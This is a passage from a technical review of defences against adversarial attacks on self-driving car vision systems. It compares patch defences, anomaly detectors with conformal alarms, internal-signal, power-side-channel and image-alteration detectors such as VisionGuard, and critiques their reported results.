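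In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared these methods under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods to design 94 patches against 11 object detectors, then measured how well each object detector found people after the defence had processed the image.

| Defence | What it outputs | Mean average precision for people | Lowest result |
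|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| SAC | A pixel mask | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| NAPGuard | Boxes around patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| NutNet | Suspicious regions | 76.5% | 55.8% |

All three helped a great deal on average, but SAC's worst result was lower than the average with no defence. SAC was the fastest method in the benchmark, although its 44 milliseconds per image would take up most of a 50-millisecond step.

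NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a defence by whether the object detector finds the attacked object rather than by how well the defence outlines the patch. That is sensible for a defence that repairs the image. For a detector that only has to raise an alarm, it would be more useful to know how many attacked frames contain at least one correct box and how many normal frames contain a false one, neither of which average precision measures.

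The same team photographed 30 of the patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. The defences' average precision was 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. A driver's view of a sign or a pedestrian ahead is often close to head-on. All three distances are shorter than the stopping distance at 30 mph.

### Tests against natural-looking false signs

Cars face other attacks besides patches on people's clothing. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to create images that a network detects as traffic signs. Their method, DiffSign, repeatedly adjusts the generated image to make an object detector report a chosen sign, while a second term in the optimisation keeps out obvious features such as the word "STOP". The result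 can look like graffiti or an advertisement.

In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The images fooled eight object detectors 82.7% of the time on average. In tests on two production cars, they made a false 5 km/h speed limit or children-crossing sign appear on the display in 97% of passes. The researchers cleared each car's memory of signs between runs. These were appearing attacks, which the earlier rooftop tests had not covered. Their high success rate fits the prediction that creating a false sign is easier than hiding a real one.

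Ma and colleagues then ran the attack against the three patch defences. It succeeded 83% of the time against NAPGuard, 58% against SAC and 44% against NutNet. NutNet stopped the attack most often, but with it running, the sign recognition network detected only 4% of genuine signs, compared with 97% with NAPGuard. The researchers don't give this figure for SAC.

A car using NutNet in this way would miss nearly every sign on the road. If it treated each masked region as an attack, it would probably raise an alarm at most signs. NAPGuard preserved the genuine signs, but so would a defence that did nothing. The 83% attack success rate against NAPGuard is about the same as DiffSign's average with no defence, so NAPGuard seems to have left most of the false signs unaltered as well as the real ones.

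The researchers attribute this poor performance to the false signs' close resemblance to genuine ones, in both visual features and statistical distribution. A defence therefore tends to mask both kinds of sign or neither. Signs may be particularly difficult because a genuine sign is already a small, bold, artificial pattern in a natural scene, much like a patch. This would explain why NutNet did so well in the benchmark with people and so badly with signs. The two studies share several researchers, and the team behind the sign study tested its own attack, so an independent repetition would be useful.

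Among the other defences, JPEG compression, added noise and several kinds of smoothing weakened the attack when the researchers applied them strongly, but didn't stop it. ContraNet, a detector that checks whether an image's meaning fits the features that the network relied on, caught the false signs that had no text but missed those that did, including some whose text people couldn't read. Ma and colleagues suggest designing defences to give more weight to text, so that an attacker would have to add readable sign text, which people would notice.

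### Attacks absent from the training data

Training makes a classifier accurate on images like those in its training set, but doesn't directly constrain how it labels other images. Suppose a detector learns from blurred and normal frames that low sharpness means an attack. Electromagnetic interference adds coloured strips with hard edges, which may make a frame sharper than a normal one. The detector would then label the frame normal with even higher confidence. The simple sharpness measure in the AD² comparison had the same weakness.

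Using many features instead of one makes this kind of failure less obvious, but doesn't rule it out. AD² has to label a new attack either "normal" or as one of the three attacks it was trained on. Any of the attack labels would still raise a useful alarm. Sahu and colleagues don't report how often a new attack gets one of these labels, although they could run a first test on their data by training the detector on two of the attacks and checking whether it flags the third.

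*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested how well NAPGuard detects patches made by a newer attack, using five sets of images. On INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs that NAPGuard had been trained on, its average precision was 99.46%. On the other four, it was 58.15%, 50.91%, 42.92% and 49.73%. NAPGuard often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch entirely.

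All five tests used patches designed against the same object detector, so a new kind of patch can't explain the drop. NAPGuard found nearly all the patches in familiar photographs but did worse on images with different surroundings and higher resolution. The paper concludes that NAPGuard copes poorly with small objects. This is a serious weakness for a car, because a patch is small in the image at the distances where there is still time to brake. In the same tests, PAD, another patch defence, sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

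Developers can respond by training on more varied attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that their collection of 94 patches improved the average precision of existing defences by 15.09%. They also argue that naturalistic patches are hard to detect because they come from a different distribution than the patches used in training. They dispute the assumption behind NAPGuard that fine detail causes the difficulty. If they are right, a broader training set should help more than a filter for fine detail.

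Such a set has to be updated continually because attackers can keep producing new designs. According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), only limited benchmark collections of patches exist, and several research teams have built their own. This makes it hard to compare detectors that were each scored on their developers' own collection. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues makes patch defences easier to compare, but its images are of people, and NutNet's results show that a score on people can be a poor predictor of performance on traffic signs.

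## Detectors trained only on normal driving

A detector can learn what normal driving looks like and measure how far each new frame departs from it, without needing examples of attacks. Normal frames are easy to collect because a car can record them whenever it drives. The method works only if an attack changes the measurement by more than it varies across normal frames.

### Three ways to measure the departure

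A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Its first half, the encoder, turns an image $x$ into a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a short code $z$. The software draws a code at random from that range, and the second half, the decoder, produces an image $\hat{x}$ from it. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

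The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second measures how far the codes stray from a standard bell curve, and it stops the network from giving each training image its own isolated code. Cai and Koutsoukos, in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), used a code of 1,024 numbers for each camera image. With so little room, the network can rebuild well only the kinds of pattern that recur in its training images. The anomaly score is the squared rebuilding error:

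$$a(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Suppose a grey road pixel has the value 0.50 and the decoder produces 0.48. The squared difference adds 0.0004 to the score. If someone paints a black line over that pixel's patch of road, its value drops to 0.05, but the decoder may still produce something close to road grey. If it produces 0.55, the pixel would add 0.25 to the score, 625 times as much as before.

Deep support vector data description leaves out the rebuilding. A network $\phi$ with weights $W$ maps each image to a point, and training pulls the points for normal images towards a fixed centre $c$:

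$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \|W_\ell\|_F^2, \qquad a(x) = \|\phi(x; W) - c\|^2$$

The second term of the training objective keeps the weights in each layer $\ell$ small. Developers set $c$ to the network's average output before this training starts. They also have to leave out bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its result. With bias terms, training could set the weights to zero and make the network output $c$ for every image. The training results would be perfect, but the detector couldn't distinguish adversarial images from normal ones.

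Deep radial basis function networks combine the detector with the driving network. Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey, in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), replaced the output layer of a steering network with one that stores a prototype $w_k$ for each class $k$. A class here is a range of steering angles. The network computes features $f(x)$ from the image, measures their distance from every prototype and picks the nearest class. It also computes the probability that the image belongs to none of them:

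$$d_k(x) = \|f(x) - w_k\|^2, \qquad P_{\text{reject}}(x) = \prod_k \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda - d_k(x)}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the distance beyond which a prototype no longer counts as a match. With three classes and $\lambda = 4$, an image at distances 1, 8 and 9 from the prototypes has a rejection probability of about 5%, while one at distances 8, 8 and 9 has a probability of about 96% because it is far from all three. Training reduces each image's distance to the correct prototype and increases its distance to the others.

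### From a score to an alarm

A rebuilding error has no natural scale, so developers need a way to decide how large is too large. Inductive conformal prediction does this by comparing each new score with the scores of normal frames that the developers kept out of training. These held-out frames form the calibration set. The p-value of a new frame is the share of calibration frames that score at least as high:

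$$p = \frac{\#\{i : a_i \ge a_{\text{new}}\}}{n}$$

Suppose ten calibration frames have the scores 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.5, 3.9, 4.4 and 5.2. A new frame with a score of 3.4 has four calibration scores above it, so its p-value is 0.4 and it looks ordinary. A frame with a score of 4.8 has only one above it, so its p-value is 0.1. A frame with a score of 6.0 has a p-value of 0, which is too strong a result to draw from ten examples. The formula $(k+1)/(n+1)$ avoids this by counting the new frame as one of the group, where $k$ is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one and $n$ is the number of calibration frames. It gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

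The method limits false alarms if the new frame and the calibration frames are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new normal frame is then equally likely to take any rank by anomaly score. With 99 calibration frames, it has a 1% chance of scoring highest of the 100, so an alarm at $p \le 0.01$ has a false positive rate of at most 1%. A poor anomaly score makes the detector miss attacks, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

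A 1% false positive rate is still far too high for a car, so Cai and Koutsoukos combine several p-values before raising an alarm. They multiply together a factor $b\,p^{\,b-1}$ for each p-value, where $b$ is between 0 and 1. With $b = 0.5$, the factor is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which equals 1 when $p$ is 0.25, 2.5 when $p$ is 0.04 and 0.625 when $p$ is 0.64. Over ten frames, the product is about 9,500 if every p-value is 0.04, although no single one would justify an alarm, and about 0.009 if every p-value is 0.64.

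To avoid choosing $b$, the researchers average over all its values:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} b\,p_i^{\,b-1}\, db$$

For ten p-values of 0.04, $M$ is about 9,000. If the p-values of normal frames are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of $M$ is 1. The chance that $M$ reaches 9,000 on ten normal frames is then at most one in 9,000.

The two kinds of network collect their $N$ p-values differently. Data description gives one score per frame, so the detector takes the last $N$ frames and raises an alarm when $M$ passes a threshold. An autoencoder can draw several codes for the same frame, so the detector rebuilds each frame $N$ times and gets $N$ p-values at once. It then adds up the evidence over time:

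$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_t - \delta)$$

Subtracting the constant $\delta$ at each frame lowers the total while frames are normal. With $\delta = 6$ and an alarm threshold of 156, one of the settings in the experiments, each frame with $\log M = 20$ adds 14 to the total. The alarm goes off at the twelfth such frame, after 0.6 seconds at 20 frames per second.

### Why successive frames strain the guarantee

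Video frames aren't exchangeable. If a normal frame contains an unusual lorry, the next twenty probably contain it too, so false alarms come in bursts. Multiplying p-values across frames makes this worse, because it treats twenty views of one lorry as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, corrected two points from their 2020 work. They had claimed that the p-values from several reconstructions of one frame are independent, but the reconstructions all start from the same frame, so they can't supply independent evidence about it. They had also assumed that frames within a short window are close enough to exchangeable, but these frames are correlated. In 2022 they chose the window length by measuring how strongly anomaly scores correlate over time, and settled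 on ten frames because the average correlation was then below 0.1. Neighbouring frames could still be much more strongly correlated than this average.

The calibration set can also cause errors. In two of their three experiments, the researchers shuffled recorded frames and split them at random between training and calibration. A calibration frame may therefore have a near-copy in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier, and get a lower anomaly score than a frame from a new drive would. The detector would then overestimate how unusual normal frames from a new drive are.

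If the frames are not exchangeable, $M$ is still a reasonable way to detect a run of small p-values, but its threshold no longer guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate. Developers have to set the threshold by experiment, as they would with any other score.

### The Vanderbilt experiments

The main driving tests of these detectors come from Vanderbilt University and date from 2020 to 2022. This early work used small networks and simple scenes.

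In the emergency braking test, a simulated car travels at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and a second brakes to stop the car one to three metres short. The researchers trained the distance network and the detectors on light rain, with CARLA's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. The rain slowly increased during the 200 test runs, and the setting went above 20 in 92 of them. In one of those 92 runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost nine metres and the car crashed.

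Both kinds of detector raised an alarm in all 92 runs with heavier rain. The ranges in the table cover two threshold settings for each row.

| Detector (2022 results) | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay | Median time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 rebuildings | 0–2 | 0.90–0.99 s | 15.5 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 rebuildings | 0 | 0.93–0.97 s | 31.4 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 rebuildings | 0–2 | 0.88–0.92 s | 64.7 ms |
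| Data description, 10 frames | 0–1 | 0.72–0.89 s | 2.4 ms |
| Data description, 15 frames | 0–2 | 0.67–0.77 s | 2.3 ms |
| Data description, 20 frames | 0–1 | 0.60–0.66 s | 2.3 ms |

Data description was faster in both senses. The autoencoder exceeded the 50 milliseconds available per frame when it rebuilt each frame 20 times, even on a desktop computer with a graphics card, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the running times as well within the limit. Comparing each frame with its nearest neighbours among the 8,160 training images took about two seconds, so the researchers trained networks to do the scoring instead.

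At 95 km/h, a car travels about 24 metres during a 0.9-second delay. The delay is partly due to the rain increasing gradually. Timing began when the rain setting passed 20, and the setting rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, so the first "abnormal" frames barely differed from normal ones. An attack that starts suddenly could trigger an alarm sooner. The researchers stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the test doesn't show whether the car could still have avoided the crash.

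The false alarm counts don't establish that false alarms are rare. A run lasts about seven seconds, so 108 normal runs amount to less than 13 minutes of driving. Zero false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 14 an hour. The researchers also searched for thresholds that gave few false alarms and short delays, apparently using the same 200 runs on which they report results.

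These counts also show that the frames were far from independent. The data description detector with 15 frames raised two false alarms at a threshold of 13, which appears to apply to the natural logarithm of $M$. If the p-values were independent, each window would have at most a one in 440,000 chance of reaching that threshold, and the roughly 15,000 windows in the normal runs would produce at most 0.03 false alarms on average.

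The second test used an actual attack, in which black lines painted on a simulated road misled CARLA's own end-to-end steering network and made the car leave its lane on a right-hand bend. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the detectors on 506 images without lines and calibrated them on another 127. They varied the position and angle of the lines over 105 runs. The car crashed in 69 of them, and the detectors flagged all 105. They show one normal run without an alarm but give no false alarm count for this test, so the 100% true positive rate is hard to interpret. Thick black lines on a plain road are also an easy case for a detector that measures reconstruction error.

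### A small car with a rejection class

Burruss and colleagues built a similar attack in the physical world by laying a black strip across a track at four places. The car, DeepNNCar, is a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with a forward camera and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They divided its 60-degree steering range into ten equal classes.

The researchers first tested the network on 908 clean frames and 120 frames with a strip. When the network rejected every frame for which "none of the classes" was its most probable answer, it rejected a quarter of the clean frames, so the researchers required a rejection probability of at least 0.6. With what appears to be this threshold, the network flagged 90.8% of the frames with a strip, and 96.4% of the frames it flagged had one. Those percentages imply 109 attacks caught and four false alarms, compared with 108 and 14 for an autoencoder.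 The researchers chose 0.6 after seeing the results on these same frames, so the network would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Even four false alarms in 908 frames would mean one about every eight seconds at the camera's 30 frames per second.

On the track, an alarm made the car stop. The car drove 12 runs with an ordinary steering network and 12 with the radial basis version.

| Result of 12 runs | Ordinary network | Radial basis network |
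|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 8 | 2 |
| Completed the track | 4 | 3 |
| Stopped after an alarm | – | 7 |

The paper's text says that the radial basis network kept the car on the track in 10 of 12 runs, but the published table reverses the two columns. This is one of the few tests in which a detector's alarm controlled a physical vehicle, though the car drove at only half a metre per second.

The radial basis network took 44 milliseconds per frame for steering and detection together, while the ordinary network took 65.4 milliseconds and the autoencoder another 53. These times come from a desktop computer with four graphics cards, not from the car. A drawback of the combined design is that the car can steer only in steps of six degrees. The radial basis network also picked exactly the right step less often on clean frames, about 78% of the time compared with 85% for the ordinary network,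 averaged over the ten classes. Neither network was off by more than one step on any of those frames.

The same paper also uses German traffic signs to test data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a network's training images. Burruss and colleagues added a yellow sticky note to pictures of signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h limits, so that a network would learn to associate the note with that speed. When they poisoned 35% of the class data, the attack worked about 90% of the time on an ordinary network and almost never on the radial basis version, but both networks failed when 70% was poisoned.

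Distance from the prototype also helped find the tampered training images, with an AUC of 1.0 when the training set contained up to 1,075 of them and 0.89 when it contained 1,434. This is useful for cleaning a training set, but it doesn't show that a car would reject an altered sign on the road.

### Scores from inside the network

An attack has to change a network's internal signals to change its output, so those signals are a good place to look for subtle attacks. *DAAIN* (2021) checks them in semantic segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian.

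DAAIN uses a normalizing flow, a network made of reversible steps. The flow $g$ transforms the internal signals $h$ of normal images into values that follow a standard bell curve. The detector can then calculate how probable any new set of signals is:

$$\log p(h) = \log p_U\big(g(h)\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g(h)}{\partial h} \right|$$

Here $p_U$ is the density of the bell curve, and the last term corrects for how much $g$ stretches the signals. For a single signal that normally averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the flow could be $g(h) = (h-5)/2$. This maps a signal of 5 to 0, the most probable value, and a signal of 11 to 3, which is about 90 times less probable. A real flow transforms many signals at once and accounts for how they vary together.

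DAAIN samples the network's internal signals because a full-size street image produces too many to process. The paper reports that the method clearly outperformed detectors adapted from image classification, and that it still caught high-impact perturbations when it sampled only a small fraction of the signals. It presents the work as a preliminary study.

A simpler method uses the uncertainty in the segmentation network's output. For each pixel, the network gives a probability $f_y$ to every class $y$, and the entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

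$$E = -\sum_y f_y \log f_y$$

Class probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for a pixel give an entropy of 0.15, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Maag and Fischer averaged the entropy over the whole image, along with two related measures, one based on the highest probability and the other on the gap between the two highest. These averages and the average probability of each class gave them a short list of numbers per image. Calculating these takes little extra time because the segmentation network runs only once. A follow-up, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), contrasts this with earlier detectors for image classifiers that used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs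 vary.

Maag and Fischer tested four detectors on photographs of German streets. Two learned only from clean images, and the third applied a threshold to average entropy. The fourth was a classifier trained on clean images and one weak attack, with a perturbation bound of 2, and tested on other attacks. The entropy threshold often did better than the two detectors trained only on clean images. The classifier did best, with accuracies of up to 100%. It reached 96.9% on an attack designed to erase pedestrians from one network's output, even though that attack left only about 15% of pixels with a wrong label. Training on even one kind of attack can therefore help a detector recognise others. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic because each one uses the best of 40 thresholds.

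### Scores from the power supply

The hardware that runs a network also gives off usable signals. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, detect adversarial images from the electricity that a chip consumes, without any access to the network's internal values. They put a small resistor in the supply line and measure the voltage across it while the chip computes the network's final layer. Detection then has four steps:

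1. Record the power use for a set of normal inputs of each class, and filter out everything except a narrow band of frequencies around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's computing activity shows up.
2. Pick one recording per class as a template and calculate how strongly the others correlate with it.
3. For a new input, calculate the correlation between its recording and the template of the class that the network has just reported.
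4. Raise an alarm if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.00001 for the difference between this correlation and the normal ones.

In the third and most important step, if an attack has made the network read a handwritten 0 as a 6, the detector compares the chip's power use with its power use on genuine sixes. The altered 0 produces the same answer through different internal signals, so the chip's power use differs.

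Across 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. The network and detector together took 2.6 milliseconds on the same chip, about 1.6 milliseconds more than the network alone. Sending the measurements to a second chip over a slow serial link raised the total to 871 milliseconds.

The statistical test that the paper describes doesn't fit these results. It is a one-sample t-test, which divides the difference by $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ normal correlations. This measures the uncertainty of their average, not the spread of single measurements. With 100 normal correlations, a difference of about half a standard deviation would be enough for an alarm, and more than 60% of normal inputs should differ from the average by that much. The researchers' software presumably calculates something else, and anyone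 who wants to repeat the experiment would first need to know what it calculates.

The tests also used handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands, not driving images. Paul and Zuzak suggest driver-assistance cameras as one application. But a car's main computer runs many programs at once, and their combined power use could mask the signal. Each template works for only one network on one type of chip, so developers would have to record new ones whenever a software update changes the network. Ageing hardware can also cause false alarms.

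### Attacks that stay within the normal range

A small perturbation may change the anomaly score by less than the score varies between normal frames. The images in the braking test contain 150,528 pixel values. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs each with a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a normal score of about 376. An attack that changes every value by 4/255, and that the decoder doesn't reproduce, adds about 37, or 10%. An ordinary change of scenery could easily add as much. At 1/255 per value, the rise is only 0.6%. Conformal p-values can't correct for this because they depend entirely on the score. Kernel PCA, another method that learns only from normal images, had the same problem with the ghost objects in Sahu and colleagues' comparison.

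Scores from inside the network avoid part of the problem but still miss some attacks. Maag and Fischer found weaker attacks harder to detect, since fewer pixels changed class. One strong attack was also hard to detect because it made the network assign large areas of the image to a few wrong classes with high confidence, which kept the uncertainty low. A radial basis network could fail in a similar way if an attack moved an image's features close to the prototype for a sharp left turn, producing a wrong steering command and a low rejection probability. The black strips on the DeepNNCar track weren't designed to move features toward a prototype.

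### Harmless novelty

The opposite failure appeared even in simulation. During one normal braking run, the autoencoder couldn't rebuild a speed limit sign, so the p-values fell and the evidence for an alarm built up until the car had passed the sign, even though nothing was wrong with the sign or the distance estimate.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detectors on real camera images from a dataset published by Ford. They trained the detectors on a drive along motorways and bridges in cloudy weather, then tested them on 50 sequences from similar conditions and 50 from a sunny residential area. With most settings, the detectors flagged all 50 sunny sequences and none of the others, after an average of 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. This is an excellent result for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but nobody had tampered with the images, so if the detectors were used to detect attacks, every flagged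 sunny sequence would be a false alarm.

One remedy is to ignore novelty that doesn't affect the driving network. The 2022 paper uses saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's output. The autoencoder's score then weights the error at each pixel by its saliency $s_{hw}$:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{HWC} \sum_{h,w,c} s_{hw}\,(x_{hwc} - \hat{x}_{hwc})^2$$

$H$, $W$ and $C$ are the image's height, width and number of colour channels. An unfamiliar sign at the roadside now adds little to the score if it does not affect the distance network's estimate. In the braking test, the maps weakened the response to the speed limit sign. They also lengthened the autoencoder's average delay from about 0.9 seconds to between 1.06 and 1.2 seconds, because slightly heavier rain had little effect on the distance estimate at first. The number of false alarms was already close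 to zero and hardly changed.

Saliency doesn't help when the driving network responds to something new but harmless, such as roadworks or a type of lorry missing from the training data. Some other monitors predict whether the car is heading for a collision instead of detecting novelty.

Developers can also add more kinds of normal driving to the training data, but Cai and Koutsoukos expect new situations to keep turning up. Each addition widens the range of images that the detector accepts. A detector trained on rain, glare and dirty lenses should raise fewer false alarms in bad weather, but it may also accept an attack that blurs the image.

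## Detectors that alter the image and check whether the answer changes

Compressing an image mildly, changing its brightness slightly or covering a corner rarely changes a network's correct answer. A wrong answer caused by an attack is often easier to change, because it depends on particular pixel values that these alterations disturb. A detector can therefore run the network on both the original image and an altered copy, and raise an alarm if the answers differ too much.

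Unlike a detector trained only on normal driving, a detector that alters the image raises no alarm at an unfamiliar type of lorry as long as the network gives much the same answer for the original and altered images.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, altered images so that many slightly different ones become identical, which leaves an attacker fewer options. One of their methods rounds each pixel value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the levels that $i$ bits can represent:

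$$v' = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i - 1)\,v\big)}{2^i - 1}$$

Rounding to four bits turns both 0.52 and 0.53 into 8/15, or about 0.533, so an attacker's change of 0.01 disappears. But near a rounding boundary, the same change grows nearly sevenfold, because 0.495 becomes 0.467 and 0.505 becomes 0.533. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this if the software relied on the rounded image alone, so they compare the answers for the original and rounded images.

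The second method replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. This removes isolated bright or dark pixels and keeps the edges of objects fairly sharp.

A useful alteration must undo the attack and preserve the answers for genuine images. Xu and colleagues measured both on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They made the attacked images from photographs that the network had classified correctly.

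| Alteration | Correct on attacked images | Correct on genuine images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 69.7% |
| Four bits per colour | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| Median of 2 × 2 pixels | 68.1% | 65.4% |
| Median of 3 × 3 pixels | 67.2% | 62.1% |

These averages cover nine attacks, and the results varied widely between attacks. Against the one-step gradient attack, four-bit rounding restored only 5% of the answers, and the 2 × 2 median restored 22%.

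A detector that combined several alterations caught 98% of attacked handwritten digits and 85% of attacked ImageNet photographs, with a false positive rate of about 5%. At 20 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm per second. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detector.

### VisionGuard's algorithm

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*, developed a simpler detector called VisionGuard, which needs only one altered copy. It works with a classifier, a network that assigns the whole image to one class:

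1. Run the classifier on the image $x$ and record $g(x)$, its list of class probabilities.
2. Compress the image as a JPEG at quality 92 out of 100 and decompress it, which gives a copy $x'$. This discards some fine detail that people hardly notice.
3. Run the same classifier on the copy to get $g(x')$.
4. Measure how far apart the two lists are.
5. Raise an alarm if the result reaches the threshold $\tau$.

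The fourth step uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D_{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The divergence from $p$ to $q$ generally differs from the divergence from $q$ to $p$, so VisionGuard calculates both and takes the smaller one as its anomaly score:

$$J(x, x') = \min\big(D_{KL}(g(x), g(x')),\; D_{KL}(g(x'), g(x))\big)$$

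Suppose a network distinguishes only stop signs from speed limit signs. It gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 in the original image, and 0.30 and 0.70 after compression. The divergence in one direction is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.30) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.70), or about 0.79 with natural logarithms. In the other direction it is about 1.03, so the score is the smaller value, 0.79. If compression only changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, the score is about 0.002.

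Comparing probabilities works better than comparing labels when the network is undecided. If the probabilities of two classes change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label changes, but the score computed from the probabilities is below 0.001.

VisionGuard doesn't require training a separate network or storing training images. Developers can keep using the same detector software after they update the driving network, although they would probably need to recheck its threshold.

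### Results on digital attacks

Kantaros and colleagues tested VisionGuard on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Each range in the table covers several strengths of the same attack.

| AUC with JPEG at quality 92 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.571–0.759 | 0.769–0.841 | 0.897–0.998 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.798–0.937 | 0.892–0.937 | 0.945–0.987 |
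| Changes to a few influential pixels | 0.717–0.917 | 0.939–0.942 | – |
| Search for the smallest effective change | 0.947–0.963 | 0.848–0.872 | 0.856–0.979 |

The ImageNet results are the most relevant to cars because ImageNet images are much larger than the others. On MNIST, performance ranged from 0.571 to 0.963 depending on the attack. The strongest one-step attack was the hardest to detect on MNIST and the easiest on ImageNet, so results on one kind of image do not reliably predict results on another.

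Detection performance also depends on the alteration used. Compression at JPEG quality 92 gave a higher AUC than at 75 or 98 for every ImageNet attack. Kantaros and colleagues also tried reducing the number of bits per colour, one of the methods in *Feature Squeezing*, and found that it detected attacks poorly.

VisionGuard's AUC values reflect how well it flags the network's ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. The researchers counted every attacked image as a positive, even if the attack had failed, along with genuine images that the network misclassified.

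Random noise hardly affected VisionGuard's score. When the researchers added enough noise to reduce the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point, the AUC for telling noisy images from clean ones was between 0.45 and 0.55, close to chance. A car's detector should ignore such noise, since a grainy image is not an attack. The researchers conclude that dust on the lens wouldn't cause false alarms either, but dust blocks or blurs part of the view, and they didn't test that.

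### A threshold chosen with attacked images

VisionGuard, which Kantaros and colleagues call attack-agnostic, uses no examples of attacks to compute its anomaly score, but it does use them to set its threshold. The researchers attack a set of clean images with one or more methods, plot the curve from which the AUC is calculated, and choose the threshold whose point is closest to the corner representing perfect detection. A different mixture of attacks could give a different threshold.

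This rule also treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally bad. Suppose one threshold catches 80% of attacks with 19% false positives, and another catches 60% with 1%. The rule selects the first because its point is 0.28 from the corner and the other's is 0.40. A car that passes thousands of genuine signs for every attacked one would be almost unusable with the first threshold.

Developers could avoid both problems by choosing a false positive rate and setting the threshold from normal frames alone, for example with conformal p-values.

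### Stickers on traffic signs

For physical attacks, the researchers collected AdvNet, a set of 2,645 photographs of genuine traffic signs and 4,007 of signs with black and white stickers. The stickers reduced one sign classifier's accuracy from 82.7% to 31.6%.

JPEG compression, which had worked well on digital attacks, gave an AUC of only 0.664 for this classifier, because a sticker is large enough to survive mild compression. Strongly brightening the image worked better, with an AUC of 0.894, because it made the black stickers less visible. Brightening would presumably help less against light-coloured stickers. Since an attack could be digital or physical, a car would need to try at least two alterations, which takes more time and creates more chances for false alarms.

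With brightening and a threshold of 0.43, VisionGuard caught 80% of the attacked signs but also flagged 19% of the genuine ones.

The paper also includes a test on frames from videos that Eykholt and colleagues had recorded for an earlier paper on sticker attacks. They filmed with a smartphone from a car that approached a stop sign at up to 20 mph, starting about 75 metres away. The researchers used every tenth frame. The classifier correctly classified all 33 frames of the clean sign but fewer than 5% of the 42 frames of attacked signs.

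When VisionGuard brightened the images, a threshold of 0.43 separated the two groups without error. With JPEG compression, the AUC was 0.774. The error-free result with brightening comes from very few frames. Even if all 33 clean frames were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 9%. The much larger AdvNet test gives a better estimate of that rate. Kaur and colleagues later combined VisionGuard's results by majority vote in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023).

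On a server processor, VisionGuard took 18 milliseconds for a small picture of a sign and 80 milliseconds for an ImageNet photograph. Kantaros and colleagues conclude that VisionGuard could check every twelfth frame from a camera that records 55 frames per second, but they appear to have mixed up two numbers. At 80 milliseconds per image, it can make about 12 checks per second, enough to check every fifth frame. Compression may take longer on the hardware inside a car.

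### Covering part of the image

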